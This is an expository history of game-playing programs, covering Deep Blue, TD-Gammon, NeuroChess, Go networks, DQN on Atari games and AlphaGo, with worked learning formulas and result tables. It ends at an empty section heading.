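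Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe Deep Blue as using a tree search and an evaluation function built from features that people chose, and no neural network. Deep Blue did add up feature values, but so did Shannon's 1950 formula, and this doesn't make either a neural network. IBM's history page wrongly counts Deep Blue among the neural networks that IBM researchers developed, stating that these could compete with human experts, "spectacularly so in the case of Deep Blue". The error may come from confusing Deep Blue with TD-Gammon, IBM's backgammon program, which did use a neural network. Neural networks became part of leading chess programs only much later.

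### The matches with Kasparov

Deep Blue played two six-game matches against Kasparov, the reigning world champion. The table gives the winner of each game.

| Match | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Game 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, February 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Draw | Draw | Kasparov | Kasparov | Kasparov 4–2 |
| New York, May 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | Draw | Draw | Draw | Deep Blue | Deep Blue 3½–2½ |

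In the first game of the 1996 match, a computer beat a reigning champion at normal tournament speed for the first time. After losing that match, IBM's team designed a new chip with a much richer evaluation function and made the evaluation adjustable between games. The 1997 victory came almost thirty years after the deadline in Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast of a computer champion.

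By the Elo formula, Deep Blue's 3½ points out of 6 correspond to a lead of about 58 rating points. Six games are too few to measure such a small difference, so the match did not establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Kasparov would have won the match by the same score if he had won the last game, but he made a mistake in the opening and lost in 19 moves. The match did show that a machine could beat the world champion under tournament conditions.

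Kasparov's most serious complaint concerned the second game. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and played quiet moves that left Kasparov without counterplay. Chess programs of the time would usually have taken the pawns, and Kasparov suggested that a strong human player had intervened. He asked for the machine's printed records. Analysts soon pointed out that he might have been able to draw the position in which he resigned, and he said this affected him for the rest of the match.

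The team denied that anyone had intervened, and IBM later published the records. By the team's account, Deep Blue first rated going after the pawns as the best plan, but a deeper search gave that plan a lower value, so the program took extra time and switched to another move. A program with search extensions would be expected to behave this way. Nobody has produced evidence of cheating, although the published records cannot completely rule it out. The accusation rested mainly on how human the moves looked.

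Kasparov's other complaints were stronger. The team could study his entire career, while he had no games by the new machine to prepare from. The team could also change the program between games. The rules allowed this, and human players prepare between games too, but it meant he was playing against a team of experts as well as a machine. He asked for another match, but IBM refused and retired Deep Blue, so no one could find out how the machine would have done against an opponent who knew its play. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he viewed the team more favourably and was more critical of both his own play and the machine's.

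Special hardware soon became unnecessary. In 1999 Hsu estimated that a newer chip could examine 30 million positions per second, perhaps enough for a desktop computer to beat the world champion. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the title from Kasparov in 2000, analysed the 1997 games with Fritz on his laptop while preparing for a match against the program Deep Fritz. He was shocked to find that Fritz played better than Deep Blue.

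## Backgammon and the first expert-level neural network, 1973 to 1998

In 1973 a single artificial neuron learned to play blackjack, a card game in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. *Punish/Reward* (Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, 1973) describes this neuron, a threshold unit that started with no knowledge of the game or its aim. Its results came close to those of the mathematician Edward Thorp's optimal strategy.

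ADALINE needed a desired output for every decision. Nobody supplied one in blackjack, so Widrow and colleagues derived it from the result. After a win, they treated every decision the unit had made as correct, and after a loss, the opposite of each decision. Suppose +1 means taking another card and the weighted sum is 0.3, so the unit takes one. By ADALINE's rule, a win gives an error of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which makes the unit more likely to take a card in that situation. A loss gives −1 − 0.3 = −1.3, which makes it less likely to. Luck can make a good decision lose or a bad one win, so the unit needs many hands to average it out.

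Widrow and colleagues called this "learning with a critic", and Widrow and Lehr date the method to the mid-1960s. It suits blackjack because a hand involves only a few decisions, but a game of backgammon usually lasts 50 to 60 moves, which is too many to reward or punish equally.

### Learning backgammon from an expert

Backgammon players race their pieces, called checkers, in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, moving according to the roll of two dice. A player who lands on a single enemy checker sends it back to the start, while two or more checkers on a point block the opponent. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that each ply has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves each, or roughly 400 possibilities, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. This makes a deep search like Deep Blue's impractical, so a program has to rely on judging positions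 well.

Gerald Tesauro, a strong backgammon player, first worked on teaching a neural network the game with Terrence Sejnowski, one of the creators of NETtalk. For the 1987 network described in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, they collected 3,202 positions with dice rolls, and Tesauro scored possible moves from −100 to +100. He could not score every move, so the training procedure skipped most of the unscored ones and gave the rest random scores between −65 and +35. The range leaned negative because a move that an expert had not commented on was more likely to be bad than good.

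A conventional program listed the legal moves, and the network scored each of them. The table shows how several versions did against Gammontool, a backgammon program from Sun Microsystems. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Network | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 24 neurons | 59% |
| One hidden layer of 24 neurons | 57% |
| No hidden neurons | 50% |
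| No noise in training | 45% |
| No expert features in the input | 41% |

Expert features, which a person chose and a program calculated in advance, made the most difference. One example was the chance that the opponent would hit an exposed checker. Tesauro and Sejnowski explained the features' importance using Minsky and Papert's concept of order. Judging a position from the raw board probably requires combining information from many points at once, and the features already combined some of that information.

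Poorly chosen inputs could also cause strange errors. One version used the same input for moves that made a new point (put a second checker on it) and moves that changed the number of checkers on a point already made. Making a new point is often valuable, so the network gave this input a large weight and then piled up checkers on points it already held. Tesauro and Sejnowski fixed this by using separate inputs.

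One network beat Tesauro 11–9 in a 20-game match, but it was very lucky. It made serious blunders in nine of the games and still won five of them. Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated that it would win only 35% to 40% of games against experts in the long run.

Tesauro then built Neurogammon, which he trained by backpropagation on recorded expert games. It won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, a competition for game-playing programs. Training this way required large amounts of expert data, and the network learned any mistakes in it. In 1987 Tesauro and Sejnowski had considered learning from the results of games much less efficient than learning from a teacher, but Tesauro later tried it.

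### Temporal-difference learning

He used TD(λ), a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had published in 1988. It is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which a program adjusts each prediction toward the next one, much as Samuel's checkers program had learned from its own later estimates. Unlike Samuel's method, TD(λ) can train hidden layers, using the slopes that backpropagation calculates.

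After each move, every weight w changes by

change in w = α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Pₜ is the network's output for position t, its estimate of White's chance of winning. The error is Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ. The slope gₜ measures how much the output for position t would rise for a small increase in w. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result z replaces the next prediction, with z = 1 if White has won and 0 if Black has.

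Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. Suppose the network has just reached its fourth position and its estimate has risen from 0.50 to 0.60. For one particular weight, let the slopes at the first three positions be 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Then

change in w = 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) × (0.3 + 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.49 × 0.2)

= 0.01 × 0.328 = 0.00328

The weight rises slightly. This change alone would raise the estimates for the first and third positions and lower the estimate for the second, but the other weights also change, and the combined effect is to raise all three.

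With λ = 0, each error corrects only the latest prediction. With λ = 1, it corrects all earlier predictions equally. If the corrections are small, those for the first position then add up to

(P₂ − P₁) + (P₃ − P₂) + … + (z − P_last) = z − P₁

so the network in effect compares every position directly with the final result. With λ = 0.7, less than 3% of a correction reaches a position ten moves back. The result of a game still influences the opening, but over many games, as better estimates of late positions improve the estimates of earlier ones.

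Nobody had proved that this would work for a network with hidden neurons. If the network also chose the moves, any change in its predictions would change its play, and therefore the results it was learning to predict. It could settle on a consistent but poor strategy.

### A network that taught itself

Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1991) describes a network that learned backgammon by playing both sides. Its only inputs were the number of checkers at each location and whose turn it was. It chose the move with the highest estimate when playing White and the lowest when playing Black. At first the weights were random and games could last thousands of moves, so Tesauro expected the network to be little more than a baseline for judging better methods.

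He compared the results with those of networks that had the same inputs but learned from expert preferences in more than 15,000 positions. Each network played 10,000 games against Gammontool, enough to measure its score to within about one percentage point. The table also includes Tesauro's rough estimates for human players.

| Player | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | About 1% |
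| Human beginner | About 40% |
| Best network trained on expert data, without expert features | 59.4% |
| Intermediate human player | About 60% |
| Neurogammon | 65% |
| Best self-taught network, without expert features | 66.2% |
| Best self-taught network, with Neurogammon's features | 73% |
| Human expert | About 75% |

The best self-taught network without expert features had 40 hidden neurons and trained on 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It beat the best network trained on expert data by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games, and tied with Neurogammon over another 10,000. Tesauro suggested that copying experts could be a disadvantage because the expert-trained networks imitated the blocking strategies of good players, which often led to complicated positions that the networks could not evaluate. The self-taught networks ran and attacked more, and learned to handle the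 positions that their own style produced.

The network also made progress on a problem Samuel had failed to solve, which was getting a program to invent its own features. Tesauro examined the weights into two hidden neurons and found that one seemed to measure who was ahead in the race and the other the prospects for an attack. But adding Neurogammon's hand-made features still improved the results considerably, so the network had not discovered everything useful in them. Tesauro's conclusion that the network had apparently solved the problem was therefore too strong.

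The improved network, with those features and 80 hidden neurons, had over 25,000 weights. It trained on more than 300,000 games, which took over a month. It won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon. In October 1991 it played 31 games in a day against Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, and lost 18 to 13. The match was too short to show a clear difference, since an equally strong opponent would win at least 18 of 31 games about a quarter of the time.

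The program Robertie played had learned its weights from self-play, but people had designed some of its inputs. In *Learning from the Machine*, Robertie (1993) called it "an astonishing achievement" and wrote that it had "no human knowledge built into it", which was true only of the earlier networks.

### TD-Gammon against the best players

These features became standard in TD-Gammon, the program Tesauro developed from the experiments. Version 2.0 had much more training and also considered the opponent's replies before choosing a move. In points play, a win before the opponent has removed any checkers earns double the stake, and either player can offer to double the stake during the game. In 1995, Tesauro reported three series of games against top players, and TD-Gammon finished slightly behind in all of them.

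| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester and others | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Luck could easily account for the apparent steady improvement in the results. If every game were worth 2 points, two equally strong players would finish 40 games about 10 points apart on average. Robertie trailed throughout the last series and won it in the final game.

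In 1979 Hans Berliner's BKG, whose evaluation function did not use a neural network, beat the world champion in a short match. The result was a misleading measure of the program's strength. Robertie later estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 for the first version of TD-Gammon.

Expert analysis provides better evidence of TD-Gammon's strength. Robertie thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players. He would have favoured it against anyone in a long session because it never got tired or careless. Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, examined dozens of its games and judged that its "positional judgment is far better than mine", though he thought he was better in some technical positions that a person could calculate. Tesauro claimed in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching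 Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that the program came extremely close to the best human players. The evidence supports this claim but does not establish that TD-Gammon was superhuman.

TD-Gammon chose moves well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which could be much larger than the difference between two moves. Tesauro thought this was because the positions a player chooses between are very similar, so the network makes nearly the same error in all of them. For example, if two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.27 and the network values them at 0.40 and 0.37, it still picks the better one.

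These errors do not cancel out in doubling decisions, which depend on the estimate itself. Tesauro had not trained the network to double, but fed its estimates into a formula from the 1970s. According to Scott's *the neural net backgammon programs* (2001), Woolsey found that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimated the risk of a loss that counts double.

The program also changed how people played. For about 30 years, experts had nearly always used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. The checker could be hit there, but if the opponent missed, it could help form a strong block. TD-Gammon rated separating the two checkers furthest from home more highly. Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the move and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 almost everyone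 used it.

The analysis was a rollout, in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. TD-Gammon made the moves for both sides, so a weakness in its play could have distorted the comparison. The players' tournament successes therefore provided useful independent support.

Others soon built similar programs. Justin Boyan's system of several cooperating networks came second in the 1992 Computer Olympiad. Scott lists JellyFish and Snowie among the programs that TD-Gammon inspired.

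### How much was due to backgammon

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair argued that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to self-play and the nature of backgammon. They tested this by replacing temporal-difference learning with a much cruder method. They started with a "champion" network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, and made a challenger by adding small random changes. The two networks played four games in two pairs, swapping sides within each pair but keeping the same dice rolls. If the challenger won at least three games, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Later challengers had to win five games out of six, and eventually seven out of eight.

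After 100,000 rounds, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best network won 45%, which they believed made it about as good as Tesauro's early self-taught networks. A related version that learned through self-play did better than versions that trained against a fixed opponent, presumably because a network playing itself always has an opponent of the right strength.

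They thought backgammon helped in two ways. The dice keep leading to new positions, so a program can't keep repeating the same few games. The outcome also stays uncertain for a long time. In their network's games, each side usually had between a 15% and an 85% chance of winning as long as the two sides' checkers could still hit or block each other, so most moves could affect the result. In chess, an early blunder can make the remaining moves almost irrelevant, and two copies of a program can keep drawing in the same way without exposing each other's weaknesses.

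Tesauro had already given similar reasons why the dice matter. He added that even backgammon games played with random moves eventually end, and that small changes in a position usually cause only small changes in the chance of winning, so networks can learn to estimate that chance more easily. Simple rules, such as avoiding exposed checkers, were also enough to beat typical beginners. His networks learned mainly such rules during the first few thousand games, and a single weighted sum can express them.

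But Tesauro disputed the claim that the cruder method had matched his. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), he tested his old networks against Pubeval under the same conditions. The one with 20 hidden neurons, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7% of 10,000 games. He estimated the difference at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in backgammon tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

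Pollack and Blair had also noted that in the original tests, Gammontool played both sides once the game became a race, which hid the networks' poor endgame. In the new tests, this made little difference. The network with 40 hidden neurons won 60.2% of its games against Pubeval when it played its own races, and 61.1% when Pubeval played them for both sides.

When Tesauro repeated Pollack and Blair's experiment, his best network won 41% of its games. Its weights had stayed so small that the hidden neurons operated only on the nearly straight middle part of their curves, so the network behaved much like a single weighted sum with no hidden layer. The dice and self-play may therefore explain how even a crude method could play respectably, but temporal-difference learning made much better use of the hidden neurons.

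### Attempts at chess and Go

Chess proved much harder than backgammon. Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes NeuroChess, which used temporal-difference learning to train an evaluation network with 175 inputs. These were hand-designed features, because moving one piece on the raw board can completely change the value of a position. NeuroChess estimated which features mattered by using a second network, trained on 120,000 expert games to predict the features two plies later. If a knight attacks the king and queen together, for example, the queen's position matters but the number of weak pawns probably does not. Without the second network, the program would have needed many examples of such attacks to learn what they had in common.

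NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games, or 13%, against the freely available program GNU-Chess when both programs searched two plies. Without the second network, it won 239. These appear to be running totals over the course of training. If so, the full system won 101 of the last 400 games, and 13% understates how well it was playing by the end. But the equal search depth favoured NeuroChess, because its evaluation took about 100 times as long to compute as a typical optimised weighted sum. When GNU-Chess searched four plies, NeuroChess won only 11 of 2,400 games.

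NeuroChess often brought its queen to the centre in the first few moves, where it was easy to attack. Thrun traced this to the expert games used in training. Masters put the queen in the centre only when it is safe, so a central queen was correlated with winning in their games, and the network learned to value it in any position. More self-play removed the error but made training far slower, because every move needed a search.

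NeuroChess could also learn a useless evaluation function that gave every position the same value, a problem Samuel had prevented with his fixed piece term. Rating every position as a draw would produce an error only at the end of a game, so Thrun made the network learn 20 times faster from final results.

In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski first tried a close copy of Tesauro's design. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The researchers used a beginners' board of 9 by 9 points instead of the full 19 by 19. Go has no dice, so they had the network choose moves partly at random during training. The network narrowly beat Wally, a weak public-domain program, only after 659,000 games of self-play.

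They then designed a network to suit the game. It predicted which player would end up with each point on the board, rather than only the score, so every finished game provided 81 results to learn from. It used convolution, applying the same small grid of weights all over the board, so that it could recognise a pattern of stones wherever it appeared. Reversing the colours of the stones reversed its evaluation. After training by self-play for 3,000 games, about 1/220 of the number needed before, the network could narrowly beat Wally.

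Training against other programs worked better still. A network that learned from games against Wally improved for about 2,000 games, then became too specialised and got worse against a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go. The researchers switched to training against that program, and after another 1,000 games their network, which had fewer than 500 weights, could reliably beat it at a low playing level. This was still far from expert play, because conventional Go programs at the time were barely better than human beginners.

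## Deep networks learn Atari games and Go, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained it by backpropagation, an established method, but with more data and computing power than earlier networks had. They used about 1.2 million labelled photographs and graphics processors, which were made for video games and do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. AlexNet had seven hidden layers, compared with one in NETtalk.

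Deep networks had been hard to train partly because of the smooth curve σ. Its slope is never more than 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by that slope at every layer. Leaving the weights aside, ten layers can shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size. AlexNet used a simpler curve, the rectifier, which outputs the sum s if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 when s is positive, so it doesn't shrink the error signal there.

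### From screen pixels to joystick moves

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, combined this kind of network with reinforcement learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that learned seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The team started from TD-Gammon, although many researchers had concluded that its method suited only backgammon after it failed to carry over to chess and Go.

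The program shrank each screen to 84 by 84 points in shades of grey. It gave the network the last four screens together, a total of 28,224 inputs, because a single screen shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. The first two layers used convolution, like Schraudolph's small-board Go network. The next layer had 256 neurons, and the output layer had one neuron for each of the game's 4 to 18 joystick actions. Judging by its layer sizes, the network had about 680,000 weights.

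Each output was an action value, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward the program will collect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. The reward is the change in the game's score, and each step of delay multiplies it by γ, a number slightly below 1. DeepMind called the design a deep Q-network, or DQN.

As in temporal-difference learning, the program corrected each estimate using a later one:

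target = r + γ × (highest action value in the next situation)

error = target − Q(s, a)

Suppose the network's estimate for moving the paddle left is 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the network's highest estimate for any action in the new situation is 1.5. With γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the error is 0.485. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for moving left.

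A program that always took the action with the highest estimated value could miss better ones. DQN therefore acted entirely at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 10% over the first million frames.

### Replaying stored experience

Learning from each action as it happened would have worked poorly, because consecutive screens are nearly identical. The network's choices also determine what it learns from. If it starts to favour moving left, nearly all its new examples come from the left side of the screen, and its weights can get stuck at poor values or grow out of control.

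Mnih and colleagues dealt with both problems by storing the last million frames of experience, along with the actions and rewards. At each step the program learned from 32 stored examples drawn at random. This mixed old and new situations, and let the network learn from the same experience many times. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely when the researchers switched off this replay of stored examples.

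In training, every gain in score counted as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring. As a result, the program could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. The settings were identical for all seven games, except that the program chose a new action on every third frame in Space Invaders and on every fourth frame in the others. The researchers made this change because the lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that made them invisible when the program used every fourth frame.

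### The Atari scores and the human baseline

The human scores in the table are an expert player's median scores after about two hours on each game. The last column shows DQN's score on a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN (average) | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
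| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues called the Beam Rider result close to human performance, though it was only about half the human score. They attributed the three lowest results to the need for a long-term strategy. DQN did best in games where a quick and accurate response to the ball or the road was enough.

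The program had also practised far longer, training on 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames per second.

In 2015 DeepMind published a test of an improved version of DQN on 49 games, with a professional games tester as the baseline. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, without sound. Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 of the games and reached more than 75% of the tester's level in more than half. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and broke the bricks from the back.

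A tester with two hours' practice is a reasonable standard for competent play but not for the best human play, so these results do not show that DQN was superhuman.

Its best-known failure was Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no better than random play. The player has to climb ladders, cross a room and avoid a rolling skull before earning any points. Random actions almost never get that far, so the program received no rewards and had nothing to learn from. The same problem held back its successors for years. According to DeepMind (2020), learning programs had consistently failed at Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing until its Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games in an enlarged set. Agent57 received extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a separate part of the program adjusted how much it explored.

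### Why Go resisted the methods that worked in chess

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 turns instead of 80. Looking four turns ahead gives about 1.5 million possible sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

Faster computers could have made up some of that difference, but a deep search also needs a good evaluation function, and nobody could write one for Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a usable first estimate of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive. That may be settled only after many more moves, or by stones on the far side of the board. Go programs that relied on alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation function therefore stayed weak.

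The first large improvement in Go programs came from replacing the evaluation function with rollouts like TD-Gammon's. Programs played out a position many times, with more or less random moves instead of dice rolls providing the variation, and counted how often each side won.

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom combined rollouts with a growing tree of positions in a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeats a short cycle thousands of times. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree, preferring those that have done well but also trying those it has rarely examined. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position and plays a rollout from there. It then uses the result to update the average for every move along the path.

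The tree therefore grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. A single rollout gives very little information about a position, but the averages improve as the simulations accumulate. In a tournament that DeepMind ran in 2015, Coulom's program Crazy Stone had an Elo rating of 1929, while GnuGo, which used older search methods, had 431. Crazy Stone still played only at the level of a strong amateur.

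### AlphaGo's networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training the networks in several stages.

They first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played by strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. The network's input was 48 numbers for each of the board's 361 points. Most came from the rules, such as the colour of a stone and how many empty points its group touched, but two showed whether a ladder, a common capturing sequence, would work there. The network had 13 layers and, judging by their sizes, about 3.9 million weights. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The best version predicted the human's move in 57% of positions it had not trained on, compared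 with 44% for the best earlier program.

A copy of this network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The blackjack neuron of 1973 had learned on the same principle. After a day of this training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

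The value network was harder to train. When Silver and colleagues used the KGS games, its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network had memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. They then had the improved policy network play more than 30 million new games against itself and took one position from each. This brought the errors to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

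AlphaGo also used rollouts, which needed a faster way to pick moves than the policy network. A weighted sum of small stone patterns picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network, and predicted the human move 24% of the time.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

At each point in the tree, the search followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

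Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N_total is the number that have tried any move from this position. The constant c was 5 in the version that played Fan Hui. The second term is a bonus for moves the policy network rates highly, and it shrinks as more simulations try the move.

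In an invented position, the search has run 100 simulations, so √N_total is 10. The policy network has spread the remaining 10% of its probability thinly over the other moves.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The search follows C. Suppose it reaches a new position that the value network rates at +0.5, and the rollout from there ends in a loss, scored as −1. AlphaGo weighted the two equally, so the position's value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25. The average for C falls to (10 × 0.30 − 0.25)/11 = 0.25, its count rises to 11, and its total drops to 0.67. The next simulation will therefore follow A, whose total is 0.71.

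When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had simulated most often. This was more reliable than choosing the move with the highest average, because a move tried only a few times can have a high average by luck.

The policy network that imitated people worked better here than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. But the stronger network's games were more useful for training the value network.

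They also measured what each part contributed by removing it. All versions in the table had about 5 seconds per move on one machine.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without rollouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |

Every version of AlphaGo that kept the policy network and the search was stronger than Crazy Stone. Using both the value network and the rollouts was far better than using either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

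### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a second-dan professional (the top rank is ninth dan). It ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. They also played five faster informal games, and Fan won two. AlphaGo won 80% of the ten games overall, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points.

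Many professionals were much stronger than Fan, so these games did not establish Silver and colleagues' claim that AlphaGo played at the level of the strongest human players. The researchers also pointed out that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it chose them better and judged them more precisely.

A later version of AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul in March 2016. It won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

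Two moves became famous. One was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Experts would normally consider that too high, and some commentators at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind's team said afterwards that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. The formula shows how a search can still find such a move. With P = 0.0001 and the constant from the Fan Hui version, the bonus for an untried move grows from 0.05 after 10,000 simulations to 0.5 after a million. A low probability from the policy network therefore delays a move without ruling it out, and once the search has tried the move, good results can lead it to keep exploring it.

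On move 78 of the fourth game, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote that the mistake was move 79, but that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances still showed it winning until about move 87.

A 4–1 result is a small sample, as Deep Blue's matches were. The evidence became much stronger in January 2017, when a new version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games against leading professionals and lost none. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than one time in twenty. The online games were fast, which favours a program, but in May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 at a slower pace.

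### AlphaGo Zero

All of these versions had learned partly from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017 by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, which used none. It started from random weights and was given only the rules. Its network received the positions of the stones, without the extra features. A single network now produced both the move probabilities p and the value v, and the search used no rollouts.

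The training loop relies on the fact that a search usually chooses better moves than the network that guides it. In each position of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations and recorded the share that went to each move, written π. It picked a move according to these shares and carried on to the end of the game, which gave the result z, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

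(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search runs 400, 1,040 and 160 simulations on them. The shares are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, so the second move did better in the search than the network predicted. The second term is 1.12, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.86 if the network's probabilities matched these shares. If the network also rated the position at +0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the network's rating of the position.

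With its new weights, the network guides a stronger search, and the results become the next training targets. Samuel's checkers program had learned from its own search in a similar way.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play as many. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, the two played 100 games under the time limits of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won them all. It used 4 of Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

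A second version, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The ratings below come from a tournament with 5 seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 3739 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, no search | 3055 |

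The network alone, without lookahead, was almost as strong as the whole system that beat Fan Hui. Adding search raised its rating by more than 2,000 Elo points.

The 100–0 score cannot be attributed only to the absence of human examples, because the design of the network had changed as well. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on the same training data, a newer kind of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. A fairer test trained two networks of the same design, one to predict human moves and the other through self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second was beating it within a day. The match with Master also suggests that learning without human examples produced stronger play, since Master had nearly the same design but used human games and features.

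AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later dropped some of them for its own variations. Ladders are among the first things a beginner is taught, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. DeepMind soon applied the same loop to chess.

### Amateurs who beat a superhuman program

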